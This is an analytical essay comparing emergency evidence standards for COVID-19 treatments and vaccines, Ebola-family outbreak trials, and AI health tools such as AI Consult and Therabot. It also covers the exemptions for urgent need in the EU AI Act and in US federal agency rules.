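Convalescent plasma is the antibody-carrying part of blood taken from people who have recovered from a disease. From April 2020, a US programme led by the Mayo Clinic gave it to more than 90,000 patients under expanded access. The programme had no control group, so researchers could only compare patients who happened to receive plasma with more antibodies with those who received plasma with fewer. The FDA authorised plasma on 23 August, and its commissioner said that it would save 35 of every 100 patients. He had mistaken a relative reduction in deaths between subgroups for an absolute one, and apologised. Parasidis and colleagues write that agency leaders drastically misrepresented the data behind authorised products, and that some authorisations came soon after the White House had publicly called for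 them.

RECOVERY needed about 11,600 patients to show that plasma did not help people in hospital. The American programme had given it to about 90,000 people, roughly eight times as many. A later American trial found that plasma with plenty of antibodies did help people who had recently fallen ill and were still at home. Of those who received it, 2.9 per cent went into hospital, compared with 6.3 per cent of the control group. Most people in the earlier programme had received plasma too late.

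The American experience was more typical than the British one. In 2021 Bugin and Woodcock of the FDA found that, of 2,895 treatment groups in COVID-19 trials worldwide, only about 5 per cent belonged to randomised trials large enough to give a reliable answer. Large numbers of patients took part in research, but most of the trials were too small or too badly designed to produce useful evidence.

### A higher standard for vaccines

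The FDA could have applied the same "may be effective" standard to COVID-19 vaccines, but it asked for much more because hundreds of millions of healthy people would receive them. According to the National Academies, Peter Marks, whose centre reviewed the vaccines, required "clear and compelling efficacy" in large phase 3 trials. A vaccine had to cut cases by at least 50 per cent, with the lower end of the margin of error above 30 per cent. The FDA also wanted a median follow-up of two months after the last dose.

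Trust was another reason, because a vaccine can help only if people take it. In an autumn 2020 poll cited by Parasidis and colleagues, only 58 per cent of Americans said they would take an authorised vaccine.

The results were far above the minimum. Pfizer's trial gave injections to more than 43,000 people and recorded 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 95 per cent. Moderna's trial, with about 30,000 people, recorded 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group. FDA authorised the two vaccines on 11 and 18 December 2020. Neither trial had shown how long protection would last or whether vaccinated people could still infect others, and neither had enough deaths to measure the vaccine's effect on mortality directly. About 21,700 people had received Pfizer's vaccine, so by the 3/n rule the trial could not exclude an injury that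 affected fewer than about one person in 7,000. Pfizer's vaccine causes a rare heart inflammation, mainly in young men, which doctors found only after millions of people had taken it.

Pfizer announced the first efficacy result for its COVID-19 vaccine 32 days before the vaccine was authorised, and more than 50,000 Americans died of the disease in that time. Starting vaccination earlier would have saved some of them, especially in nursing homes, but not most, because protection takes a couple of weeks to build and the first shipments held only about 2.9 million doses. Soon after authorisation, the companies offered the vaccine to their placebo groups, which weakened the evidence by ending the comparison between vaccinated and unvaccinated participants.

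### Estimates of deaths averted

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths worldwide in the year from December 2020, or 14.4 million when the model used only officially reported COVID-19 deaths. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* (Ioannidis et al., 2025) estimated that they prevented about 2.5 million deaths over nearly four years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million, or about one death for every 5,400 doses.

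The estimates differ mostly in what they assume would have happened without vaccines. Watson's team simulated the epidemic in each country, then removed the vaccines and let the virus spread among people who had not yet had it, assuming that people would have mixed as much as they actually did. People would probably have been more careful as deaths rose, so the figure is likely too high. Ioannidis's team multiplied estimates of how many people caught the virus, how deadly it was and how well vaccines prevented death. They assumed a less deadly virus and weaker protection, and largely left out the infections that vaccinated people did not pass on, which lowers their figure.

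Watson's figure is also roughly how many more people would have died if the vaccines had arrived a year later. Ioannidis's team attributes 57 per cent of the lives saved to the Omicron period, which began around the end of 2021, so their comparable figure, for the period before Omicron, is about 1.1 million. Even on the lowest estimate, then, the speed of these vaccines saved about a million lives, and they still went through full-size randomised trials.

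### Four days in Uganda, 161 in the DRC

On 30 January 2025, Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of the Ebola virus with no licensed vaccine. A randomised ring-vaccination trial began four days later. In Global Health Now's *Launching a Vaccine Trial During an Ebola Outbreak* (2025), Swati Gupta of IAVI, the non-profit that supplied the vaccine, credited the quick start to planning and resources already in place. Northeast Herald's *Ebola vaccination trial begins following recent outbreak* reports that research teams had trained for such a trial in 2022. That year's outbreak had shown the need for preparation, because the first experimental doses reached Uganda 79 days after it was declared, when there were no patients left.

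The 2025 trial started fast enough, but the outbreak had only 14 cases and four deaths (IAVI, 2025), too few for any trial design to measure a vaccine's efficacy.

Rwanda had moved nearly as fast against Marburg virus in 2024. St Vincent Times' *Sabin Vaccine Institute Begins Marburg Vaccine Trial in U.S* reports that more than 1,700 people, mostly health workers, received an experimental vaccine in an open-label trial, meaning participants knew what they were getting. The first doses arrived within nine days. About 23 per cent of patients in the outbreak died, compared with a historical average of about 50 per cent, but early detection and good hospital care could explain the lower death rate as easily as the vaccine could.

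In 2026 the DRC had the opposite problem from Uganda's: it had many cases, but nobody had a tested vaccine in store. On 15 May it declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, another relative of Ebola virus. By 30 November it had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026). Researchers had neglected the virus because it had caused only two earlier outbreaks, as Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026) explains.

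The treatment trial, PARTNERS, came first. WHO's *Patient enrolment begins in a scientific trial* (2026) reported on 2 July that it had opened, 48 days into the outbreak. According to El Financiero's *¿Vacuna contra el ébola?* (2026), the trial randomly assigns patients to an antibody treatment called MBP134, to remdesivir, to both or to supportive care alone. With 400 patients, 100 would get each option, but each drug's effect could be judged by comparing the 200 who got it with the 200 who didn't, provided that the drugs don't interfere with each other. Patients given supportive care alone receive no experimental drug for a disease that kills about half the people who get it, which critics in 2014 thought unacceptable. Remdesivir's poor result in the PALM trial makes it easier to believe that these patients may lose nothing.

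The vaccine trial, Tumaini, gave its first doses on 23 October, 161 days after the outbreak was declared. It uses ring vaccination and started with Ervebo, which is licensed only against Ebola virus itself. On 31 July, after promising studies in monkeys and ferrets, WHO's advisers had recommended testing it. The DRC had confirmed 9,552 cases by 21 October, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). Results are expected in early 2027, according to allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances*.

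On 9 November the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) called for an end to the rule that ties Ervebo to research protocols, in Epicentre's *Waiting Is Not an Option* (2026). It argued that Ervebo has a good safety record, that vaccines made for Bundibugyo were months away, and that the trials would reach only a small fraction of those at risk. allAfrica's *Attendre n'est pas une option* reports that MSF's teams had also seen fewer cases and perhaps fewer deaths among people who had received Ervebo before the outbreak. This is weak evidence of protection, because those people may differ from others in where they live, what work they do and how soon they reach a clinic.

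The rest of MSF's argument is strong. Suppose that 3 in 100 contacts of a patient would fall ill and half of those would die, and that Ervebo would halve the deaths if it works on this virus. If it works, it would save 75 lives for every 10,000 contacts vaccinated. Even if it also killed one person in 10,000, giving it would be worthwhile if its chance of working were above about 1.3 per cent.

This leaves out some risks. Ervebo often causes a brief fever that is hard to tell from early Ebola, and health workers who feel protected may take fewer precautions. If contacts can get the vaccine outside the trial, the trial could also have too few people for its comparison. WHO therefore recommends Ervebo against Bundibugyo only within research, as The Standard's *The vaccine being tested against a virus it was never made for* reports. MSF itself has been following 20,000 frontline workers who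 receive it, but NDTV's *WHO And Doctors Without Borders Collaborate On Ebola Vaccine Trials* describes that study as observational.

Supply may matter more than the rule. The DRC asked for 500,000 doses in August and got 70,000, according to Boursorama's *MSF appelle à élargir d'urgence l'accès au vaccin Ervebo* (2026). Most people therefore have to wait whatever the rule is, and a trial can compare them with those already vaccinated without making anyone wait longer. The best policy is probably to keep Ervebo within the trial in zones where Tumaini's teams work and to offer it, with careful records, in zones they can't reach. WHO's conditions for unproven treatments also support this approach.

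### Faster testing and less testing

Governments and companies saved time in four ways during these emergencies, and only the last left doctors knowing less about a product when it reached the public.

| How they saved time | Example | Who bears the cost if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing before the outbreak | Uganda had a protocol, trained staff and doses ready in 2025 | Funders, if no outbreak comes |
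| Overlapping stages | Pfizer ran the phases of its COVID-19 vaccine trial as one continuous study | Trial participants, who join when less is known |
| Manufacturing at risk | The Serum Institute of India made 620,000 doses of a Bundibugyo vaccine before anyone had tested it in people | Whoever paid for the doses |
| Accepting less evidence | FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine and plasma without a large randomised trial | Patients, who may never learn that a product is useless |

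Manufacturing at risk means making a product before anyone knows whether it works. The Serum Institute made its vaccine doses in two weeks, according to ARY News' *UK begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* (2026). Making doses early means people can have the vaccine months sooner if it works, but the doses are thrown away if it fails.

Participants face some risk when trial stages overlap. The Standard's *WHO clears path for Ebola vaccine trial as Bundibugyo outbreak surges* reports that WHO's advisers sent Ervebo to phase 3 against Bundibugyo virus without a separate phase 2 trial. That was reasonable because hundreds of thousands of people had already taken the vaccine, but it would be much riskier with a new one.

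Releasing a product on less evidence can do harm even when the product itself seems harmless. In the spring of 2020 FDA let companies sell antibody tests that the companies had checked themselves. Suppose that 2 per cent of people had had COVID-19, and that a test caught 90 per cent of them but also gave a positive result to 5 per cent of everyone else. Of 1,000 people, 18 would test positive correctly and 49 wrongly, so nearly three-quarters of those who thought they might be immune would be mistaken, and could infect others. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran FDA's device centre, told the National Academies workshop that poor tests had reached the market while some officials promoted them as a way to reopen the economy. South Korea also got tests out quickly, but it had invested in them beforehand and had a central system to check them.

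Some emergencies rule out a controlled trial. No one can ethically expose volunteers to airborne anthrax or nerve gas, and since 2002 the FDA has been able to approve treatments for such threats based on animal studies. Congress wrote the emergency authorisation law with those attacks in mind, which helps explain why its standard is so low. Small outbreaks pose a milder version of the problem, because they can end before a trial has enrolled enough patients. PARTNERS can pause when an outbreak ends and resume in the next one, combining the patients from both. If the ZMapp trial had been able to do the same, it could have continued in the DRC in 2018.

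## AI in health services that lack clinicians

A shortage of doctors, unlike an outbreak, usually lasts for decades. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider (Dartmouth, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, 2025). The need for care in such places may be as serious as in an epidemic, but it will still be there next year, so there is time to run a trial, although some developers and officials argue that patients can't wait for proof that AI helps them.

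### Three comparisons

Someone who calls AI good enough for a clinic without doctors may be comparing it with a good clinician, with the care patients get now, or with no care at all. The same product can do badly in one comparison and well in another. Suppose an app gives the right advice to 75 of every 100 people, while a good doctor would give it to 90 and the local clinic to 60, and 30 would do the right thing without advice.

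Suppose that 1,000 people in a rural district use the app. Without it, 500 of them would have had no care, 400 would have gone to the clinic and 100 would have seen a good doctor. The app leads to 225 more right decisions among the 500 and 60 more among the 400, but 15 fewer among the 100, for a net gain of 270. Now suppose that 1,000 people use the same app in a city, where 700 of them would otherwise have seen a good doctor, 200 would have gone to the clinic and 100 would have had no care. There the app leads to 30 fewer right decisions overall.

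A developer who appeals to the shortage therefore has to show who will use the product and what they would otherwise have done. As with Pfizer's antibiotic in Kano, "better than nothing" is a fair defence only if the people who receive it would otherwise have had no care. Much of the early evidence doesn't address this, because researchers compared language models' and clinicians' answers to the same written cases, with no patient's health at stake. The models sometimes matched or beat the clinicians.

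### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see clinical officers, who study for three years and then do a supervised year of practice. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that checks an officer's notes for mistakes using GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose language model. Officers see a green tick, a yellow bell they can ignore or a red warning they must acknowledge, and they still make every decision. According to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an officer named Vyonne Njeri was about to treat a four-month-old boy for a cold when a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

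Penda and OpenAI studied AI Consult from January to April 2025. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics, so the study compared it with the care Penda's patients already got. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits. Physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* says the result felt like a turning point to people who had waited years for evidence from real clinics.

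Going by the published figures, the physicians found a treatment error in about 57 per cent of visits without the tool and 49 per cent with it. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 4.3 per cent of those treated without the tool and 3.8 per cent of those treated with it said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60 per cent of patients didn't answer. Most of the errors evidently did not stop people from recovering, probably because many had coughs and fevers that clear up anyway. An error in the notes is therefore a surrogate endpoint, and nobody knows how well it predicts harm.

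The error rate is also a surrogate that AI Consult can improve directly, because the tool prompts officers to record more and the physicians judged only what the officers had recorded. An officer who always listened to patients' chests but seldom wrote it down would seem to improve just by recording it. Two physicians reading the same notes agreed only modestly on whether there was an error. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis, which is a reason to want an independent trial.

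The software had little effect until Penda managed how officers used it. Penda also ran it in the background for officers who couldn't see its alerts, and in the first month both groups left serious alerts unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits. Penda then coached the officers who had the tool and told them how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved serious alerts fell to 20 per cent in their group and stayed at about 40 per cent in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3 per cent in the first month, which could have been chance, and 12.7 per cent afterwards. A health ministry that bought the software without managing its use might see only the smaller reduction.

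There was also a cheaper alternative to AI. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added simple decision trees for common conditions to its electronic records and took other steps to improve quality. Within a year, the share of care that followed guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Penda wanted something broader because the decision trees covered few conditions, but a clinic that has done neither should compare AI with these measures as well as with its present care.

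### The trial that followed patients

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial at all 16 clinics, funded by the Gates Foundation. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and asked experts to judge whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) in the group without it.

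Michigan Public nevertheless reports a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures, which was not statistically significant. That figure is adjusted for the clinic and the officer, which matters because the trial randomised officers rather than patients, and the share of patients seen with AI varied between clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose AI cuts failures from 4 to 3 per cent at a clinic with sicker patients and from 1 to 0.75 per cent at another. If 700 of 1,000 AI patients attend the first clinic but only 300 of 1,000 others do, the overall failure rate is about 2.3 per cent with AI and 1.9 per cent without, even though AI helped at both clinics.

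The adjustment is reasonable, but the adjusted result is still compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. AI Consult probably doesn't have a large effect on short-term recovery at these clinics, and it may have none. The experts again preferred the notes written with AI. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that improvement in its headline and the unchanged patient outcomes below it.

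Officers may not have used the advice enough. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only 20 per cent of these cases and ignored it in 23 per cent, and the experts thought most of the officers' responses were unjustified. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. A trial with coaching might find a benefit, but this trial is not evidence that it would.

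Nobody found that AI Consult had caused a death or a hospital admission. But by the 3/n rule, a trial with 4,693 patients in the AI group can't rule out serious injury to as many as one patient in about 1,560. The trial also excluded people who needed emergency treatment, whom bad advice could harm most.

Bilal Mateen, who worked on the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, because treatment seldom fails in primary care. The investigators decided not to extend the trial, citing logistics and resources. But Penda's earlier study included about 40,000 visits by consenting patients in 11 weeks, and at that pace its clinics would reach 139,000 in roughly nine months. The AI costs about 4 cents per patient, so most of the expense would be following up with patients to learn how they fared. Britain's RECOVERY trial kept follow-up inexpensive by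 using one short form and national records, but Kenyan researchers might have to rely on telephone calls.

The trial didn't study access to care. Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes with or without AI, so the tool gave the officers some of the knowledge of a more senior colleague but no extra time to see patients. Better advice may still matter a great deal, because about 60 per cent of the deaths that health care could prevent in poorer countries occur among people who had already reached a clinic or hospital. For those people, AI-assisted care should be compared with the care they received. The trial provides little evidence about villages with no clinical officer, or about rural public clinics, where there may be more mistakes to prevent but also fewer computers, tests and drugs.

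### Therabot and the waiting list

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a chatbot, for people who have no therapist. In 2024 Heinz, Jacobson and their colleagues randomly assigned 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list. Dartmouth announced that depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent, which the researchers compared with the results of ordinary therapy.

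Users of the chatbot Therabot improved by 7.93 points over eight weeks on a standard depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, while people on a waiting list improved by 4.22, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Only the difference of about 3.7 points, a little under half of the users' improvement, can be credited to Therabot. That is still worth having for someone with no treatment. But comparison with a waiting list can exaggerate any treatment's benefit, because people who expect help later may not look for it elsewhere, and those who get the chatbot know they have it. A psychologist's letter, MindSite News' *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, makes a similar objection and adds that the chatbot's developers tested their own product.

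Nobody in the Therabot trial was assigned to a human therapist, so the comparison with ordinary therapy relies on results from other studies, which had different patients. The trial is evidence that Therabot is better than waiting, but it can't show that a patient who has a therapist would do as well with the chatbot.

Staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected it 13 times, for instance when it gave medical advice, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. The trial had 106 users, and at the same rate a million users would require about 140,000 safety interventions. Reading conversations takes less time than holding them, so a few staff could probably look after many patients, but they would still need somewhere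 to send those in danger. Heinz said that no such chatbot was ready to work on its own.

The chatbot trials left out the most severely ill people. DecenTrialz's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*, a copy of one trial's registration, excludes people under treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a review that pools other trials, leaves out similar groups. These exclusions protect participants, but such trials can't justify releasing a chatbot to meet severe need, because they didn't include the people who have that need.

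None of the three studies followed patients for longer than eight weeks, so none measured lasting health.

| Study | People and setting | Comparison | What it measured | Who was left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, first study | 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics | Usual care at the same clinics | Errors in the notes; how patients felt after 8 days | Telephone and dental visits, routine baby care, a blood pressure programme |
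| AI Consult, later trial | 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and near Nairobi | Usual care at the same clinics | Treatment failure within 14 days | Emergencies, planned visits, people who could not consent or be followed up |
| Therabot | 210 adults across the United States | Waiting list | Symptoms after 4 and 8 weeks | People under treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or psychosis |

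### Decisions made on grounds of access

Governments and funders have not waited for longer studies. In January 2026 Utah announced that it would let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The system can renew about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions, but not controlled substances such as opioids. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs.

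Renewing a prescription is a narrower task than diagnosis, since a doctor has already prescribed the drug and the patient has already taken it. Without the AI system, a doctor would renew the prescription, perhaps after a delay, or the patient would have a gap in treatment. The main danger is that the system renews a drug the patient should have stopped. If doctors find no dangerous renewals among the first 250, the true rate could still be about one in 83, so they should keep checking a sample. The company also reported that its AI agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases, but planning urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. Utah said it would track delays, safety and whether patients kept taking their drugs. To interpret the figures, it would need to compare them with those for similar patients whose doctors renew their prescriptions.

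The same month, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a larger plan, Horizon 1000, to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. The plan has $50 million in funding, technology and support. Bill Gates justified it by sub-Saharan Africa's shortage of nearly six million health workers, which he said no hiring drive could fill in the foreseeable future. The foundation had also funded the Kenyan trial. A paper submitted the month before the announcement reported that the trial found no significant benefit to patients.

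That is a reason to learn from the rollout rather than abandon the plan, because the tools may differ and many clinics are worse off than Penda's. A thousand clinics can't all start on the same day, so the organisers could choose the order by lot and compare clinics that have the tools with those still waiting, as the Ebola vaccine trial in Guinea compared rings of contacts vaccinated immediately with rings vaccinated later. No clinic would get the tools later than it would have anyway. Taking 139 patients from each clinic would give Mateen's 139,000, but patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other, so the organisers would need more, though probably only a few hundred per clinic.

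American regulators have been more cautious about therapy. On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI for mental health, when the agency had authorised no such product. The FDA asked the advisers to consider a chatbot that doctors prescribe to adults with depression, and then versions sold without a prescription or used to treat children. Each step widens access and removes a safeguard. A doctor who prescribes a chatbot can rule out psychosis first and notice if the patient gets worse, but someone who downloads it on their own may have no one to do either.

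In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI. Licensed therapists there may use AI for paperwork and similar support, but not to make treatment decisions or conduct therapy, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a similar ban that year. Utah instead requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies may do with users' data. A ban like Illinois's protects people from bad chatbots but also blocks good ones, even in counties with no therapist. Utah's rules allow useful chatbots, but disclosing that a chatbot is AI doesn't show that it helps people.

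### Safeguards before release, or monitoring afterwards

Some health AI already operates without a clinician present. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, similar tools for tuberculosis and diabetic eye disease in Zambia, and chatbots in Ghana that advise people over the phone whether to seek care. According to the paper, patients are generally not told that software has assessed them, and have no formal way to ask a person to check the result.

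Brown and Yamoah propose three conditions. Patients should hear in plain words, in their own language, that a computer has analysed their data. A patient or clinician must be able to have a person review the result before anyone acts on it. Patients and clinicians should each get an explanation they can use. Brown and Yamoah also want health services to demand evidence, before buying a product, that it works in people like their own patients. A tool that reads X-rays well in one country may do worse where more people have HIV or old lung damage.

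Human review seems the hardest condition to meet, because health services usually buy the software when they have nobody to read X-rays. But the proposal requires a route to review, which could mean sending a disputed X-ray to a radiologist in another city. If that is impossible, strictly enforcing the requirement would leave patients with no reading at all. Brown and Yamoah call their principles hypotheses, and nobody has tested whether disclosure changes what patients do or how many ask for review.

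The tuberculosis software also shows that AI can pass the kind of evaluation used in medicine without a clinician. An early version in Tanzania rated a patient with tuberculosis as more likely to have the disease than one without it 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Later versions improved, and in 2021 WHO recommended such software as an alternative to human readers when screening people aged 15 or over. A laboratory test can catch a false alarm, but a missed case is worse because the patient goes home untreated and may infect others who never agreed to the risk.

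*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a paper for the American think tank Paragon Health Institute, puts more weight on surveillance after release. Coleman and Pencina would keep the FDA's review of medical devices without expanding it. They argue that some AI gives different answers to the same input, or performs differently as its data change, and that a longer review before release would miss faults that appear only later. Delay also harms patients if it keeps a lifesaving device off the market.

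Coleman and Pencina would concentrate monitoring on devices that are unpredictable and capable of real harm. If a device adapts to new data, its maker's original test cases could be rerun at intervals that lengthen if the device proves stable. If the unpredictability lies in the program itself, hospitals would collect errors and safety events from their electronic records and pool them in a shared registry. Participation would be voluntary, but they expect fear of lawsuits to persuade companies to join.

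Monitoring after release could catch software that starts to fail, but without a comparison group it can't show whether the software helps. Monitoring is also easiest in the places that need the software least, such as hospitals with good electronic records and a legal department. A clinic that lacks staff to see patients will probably also lack staff to report errors. Under-served clinics therefore need either more evidence before release or a funder who pays for the monitoring along with the software.

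### A defined use, a real comparison and a way to stop

Medical rules for early release can work for AI if the product has a defined use. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a London trial that offered a chatbot called Wysa to people on waiting lists for psychological therapy and compared them with others who waited without it. These patients had no available alternative while they waited, and the health service knew who they were. A service could release such a chatbot only to these patients, record who got worse and end each patient's access when their therapy began.

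AI models also change faster than drugs. By the time Agweyu and colleagues published their trial in 2026, GPT-4o was an old model, and they describe their result as a benchmark for its time rather than a fixed estimate. A newer model will probably give better advice, but trials are meant to check whether it does. As an inexpensive first step, a clinic can use Penda's silent mode to run the new model on the same visits without showing clinicians its alerts, compare them with the old model's, and keep the old model if the new one does worse. Patients' outcomes would still need checking after a large change.

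These conditions mostly don't apply to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The FDA regulates software as a medical device largely according to its maker's intended use, and a company that sells a general assistant needn't claim that it treats any illness. Yet people use such assistants for health advice and comfort. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that was over a million people a week, many of whom would have been excluded from a trial because they were suicidal.

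A company that claims to offer treatment faces stricter regulation than one that doesn't. Woebot Health tested its therapy chatbot for years, and *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports a two-week trial comparing a generative AI version with a rule-based one. Neither version had FDA clearance or was generally available. In 2025 the company closed its existing app, which its founder blamed largely on the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA's requirements. Its former users could still use ChatGPT, which had met none of FDA's requirements for a treatment.

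For many people, the realistic alternative to a therapy chatbot is a general-purpose chatbot. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* describes a pilot trial that compared the two. Participants used a chatbot trained in a brief form of therapy, a chatbot based on ChatGPT-4o without that training, or neither. They weren't seeking treatment, so the trial can't settle what would help patients, but a trial with the same design could if it enrolled people who were.

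A chatbot is technically easier to stop than a drug, because the company can change or withdraw it for everyone within hours. But no health regulator has set a rate of harm at which a company must do so, and some users become attached to a chatbot. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored the model to paying customers within days.

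## Exceptions for urgent need in AI rules, and proposals to copy drug regulation

Few AI rules weigh need against risk, but the European Union's AI Act and the US government's rules for its own agencies both let officials exempt an AI system from some checks when the need is urgent.

### Europe's exception for high-risk AI

The AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks emergency calls, screens job applicants or identifies people by their faces. Before a company sells one, it must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on data, accuracy, human oversight and security. Article 46 lets a country's market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale there, allow a particular system onto the market before that assessment is complete. The reasons must be exceptional and concern public security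 or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. *Recital 130* justifies the exception on the grounds that rapid access to new technology may be crucial for people's health and safety.

Suppose floods have overwhelmed a region's emergency line, and a company has unassessed software that could pick out the most urgent calls. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure*, a national authority may allow the software in its own country for a limited period while the company finishes the assessment without undue delay. The article sets no fixed deadline for the assessment. Other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object, and if the Commission finds the permission unjustified, the authority must withdraw it. When a threat to life is imminent, police and civil protection services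 may use a system first and ask permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced, though this doesn't undo actions they have already taken based on it.

Article 46 lets a company release a system without finishing the conformity assessment, but the authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements. An American emergency use authorisation (EUA), by contrast, lowers the standard. For most high-risk uses, including emergency calls, the company normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, with no outside body involved, so the emergency route could in principle bring more outside scrutiny than the ordinary one. But during a flood, the authority would probably have to rely on the company's own documents.

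Article 46 also doesn't cover AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Only the exceptions in those laws apply. The medical device law has an exception for devices whose use is in the interest of public health or of patients' safety or health.

Companies currently have few duties from which they could be exempted. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It did not change Article 46. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

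This postponement relaxes the rules far more than Article 46 does, and it applies regardless of need. A company that screens job applicants gets the same extra time as one that helps find flood victims. The legislators had a fair reason, since companies can hardly follow standards that don't exist yet, but the people affected get less protection in the meantime, whether or not they needed the product.

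### Waivers in US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, and it was still on the White House list in July 2026, with no replacement. It covers AI that agencies use, except national security systems, but not AI that companies sell to the public. According to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), agencies must apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect people. If they can't reduce the risks adequately, they must stop using it. The safeguards include testing before use, an assessment of likely effects, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put them in place.

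An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of these safeguards for a particular system after a written assessment of the system's risks in its setting. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the officer may do this only if the safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to ...".

After a hurricane, for example, an agency might want software that finds damaged houses in aerial photographs. A month of testing could leave people trapped, so testing would increase the risk to safety. An agency with a backlog of benefit claims might argue that testing would impede its operations. That argument is much weaker because the agency has the need, but claimants would bear the risk of wrong refusals.

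The chief AI officer must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days but doesn't need its approval. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver and its justification. If the system is secret, the agency must still disclose how many safeguards it has waived. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the waiver process comes from a Biden-era memo and that the explicit duty to disclose is new. Disclosure lets outsiders examine the reasons, which is what Largent and colleagues wanted from the FDA. The weak point is that the memorandum also gives the officer who decides on waivers the job of promoting AI in the agency.

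| | EUA | AI Act, Article 46 | US agency waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Declared emergency and a serious or life-threatening disease | Exceptional reasons of security, life and health, the environment or key infrastructure | A safeguard would increase overall risk or impede critical operations |
| Evidence | Product "may be effective", and benefits outweigh risks | Authority concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements | Written assessment of the system's risks in its setting |
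| Alternatives | No adequate, approved and available alternative | No condition | No condition |
| Expiry | When the declaration ends or the government revokes it | Limited period, with no fixed maximum | No end date in OMB's reporting rules; the officer may revoke it |
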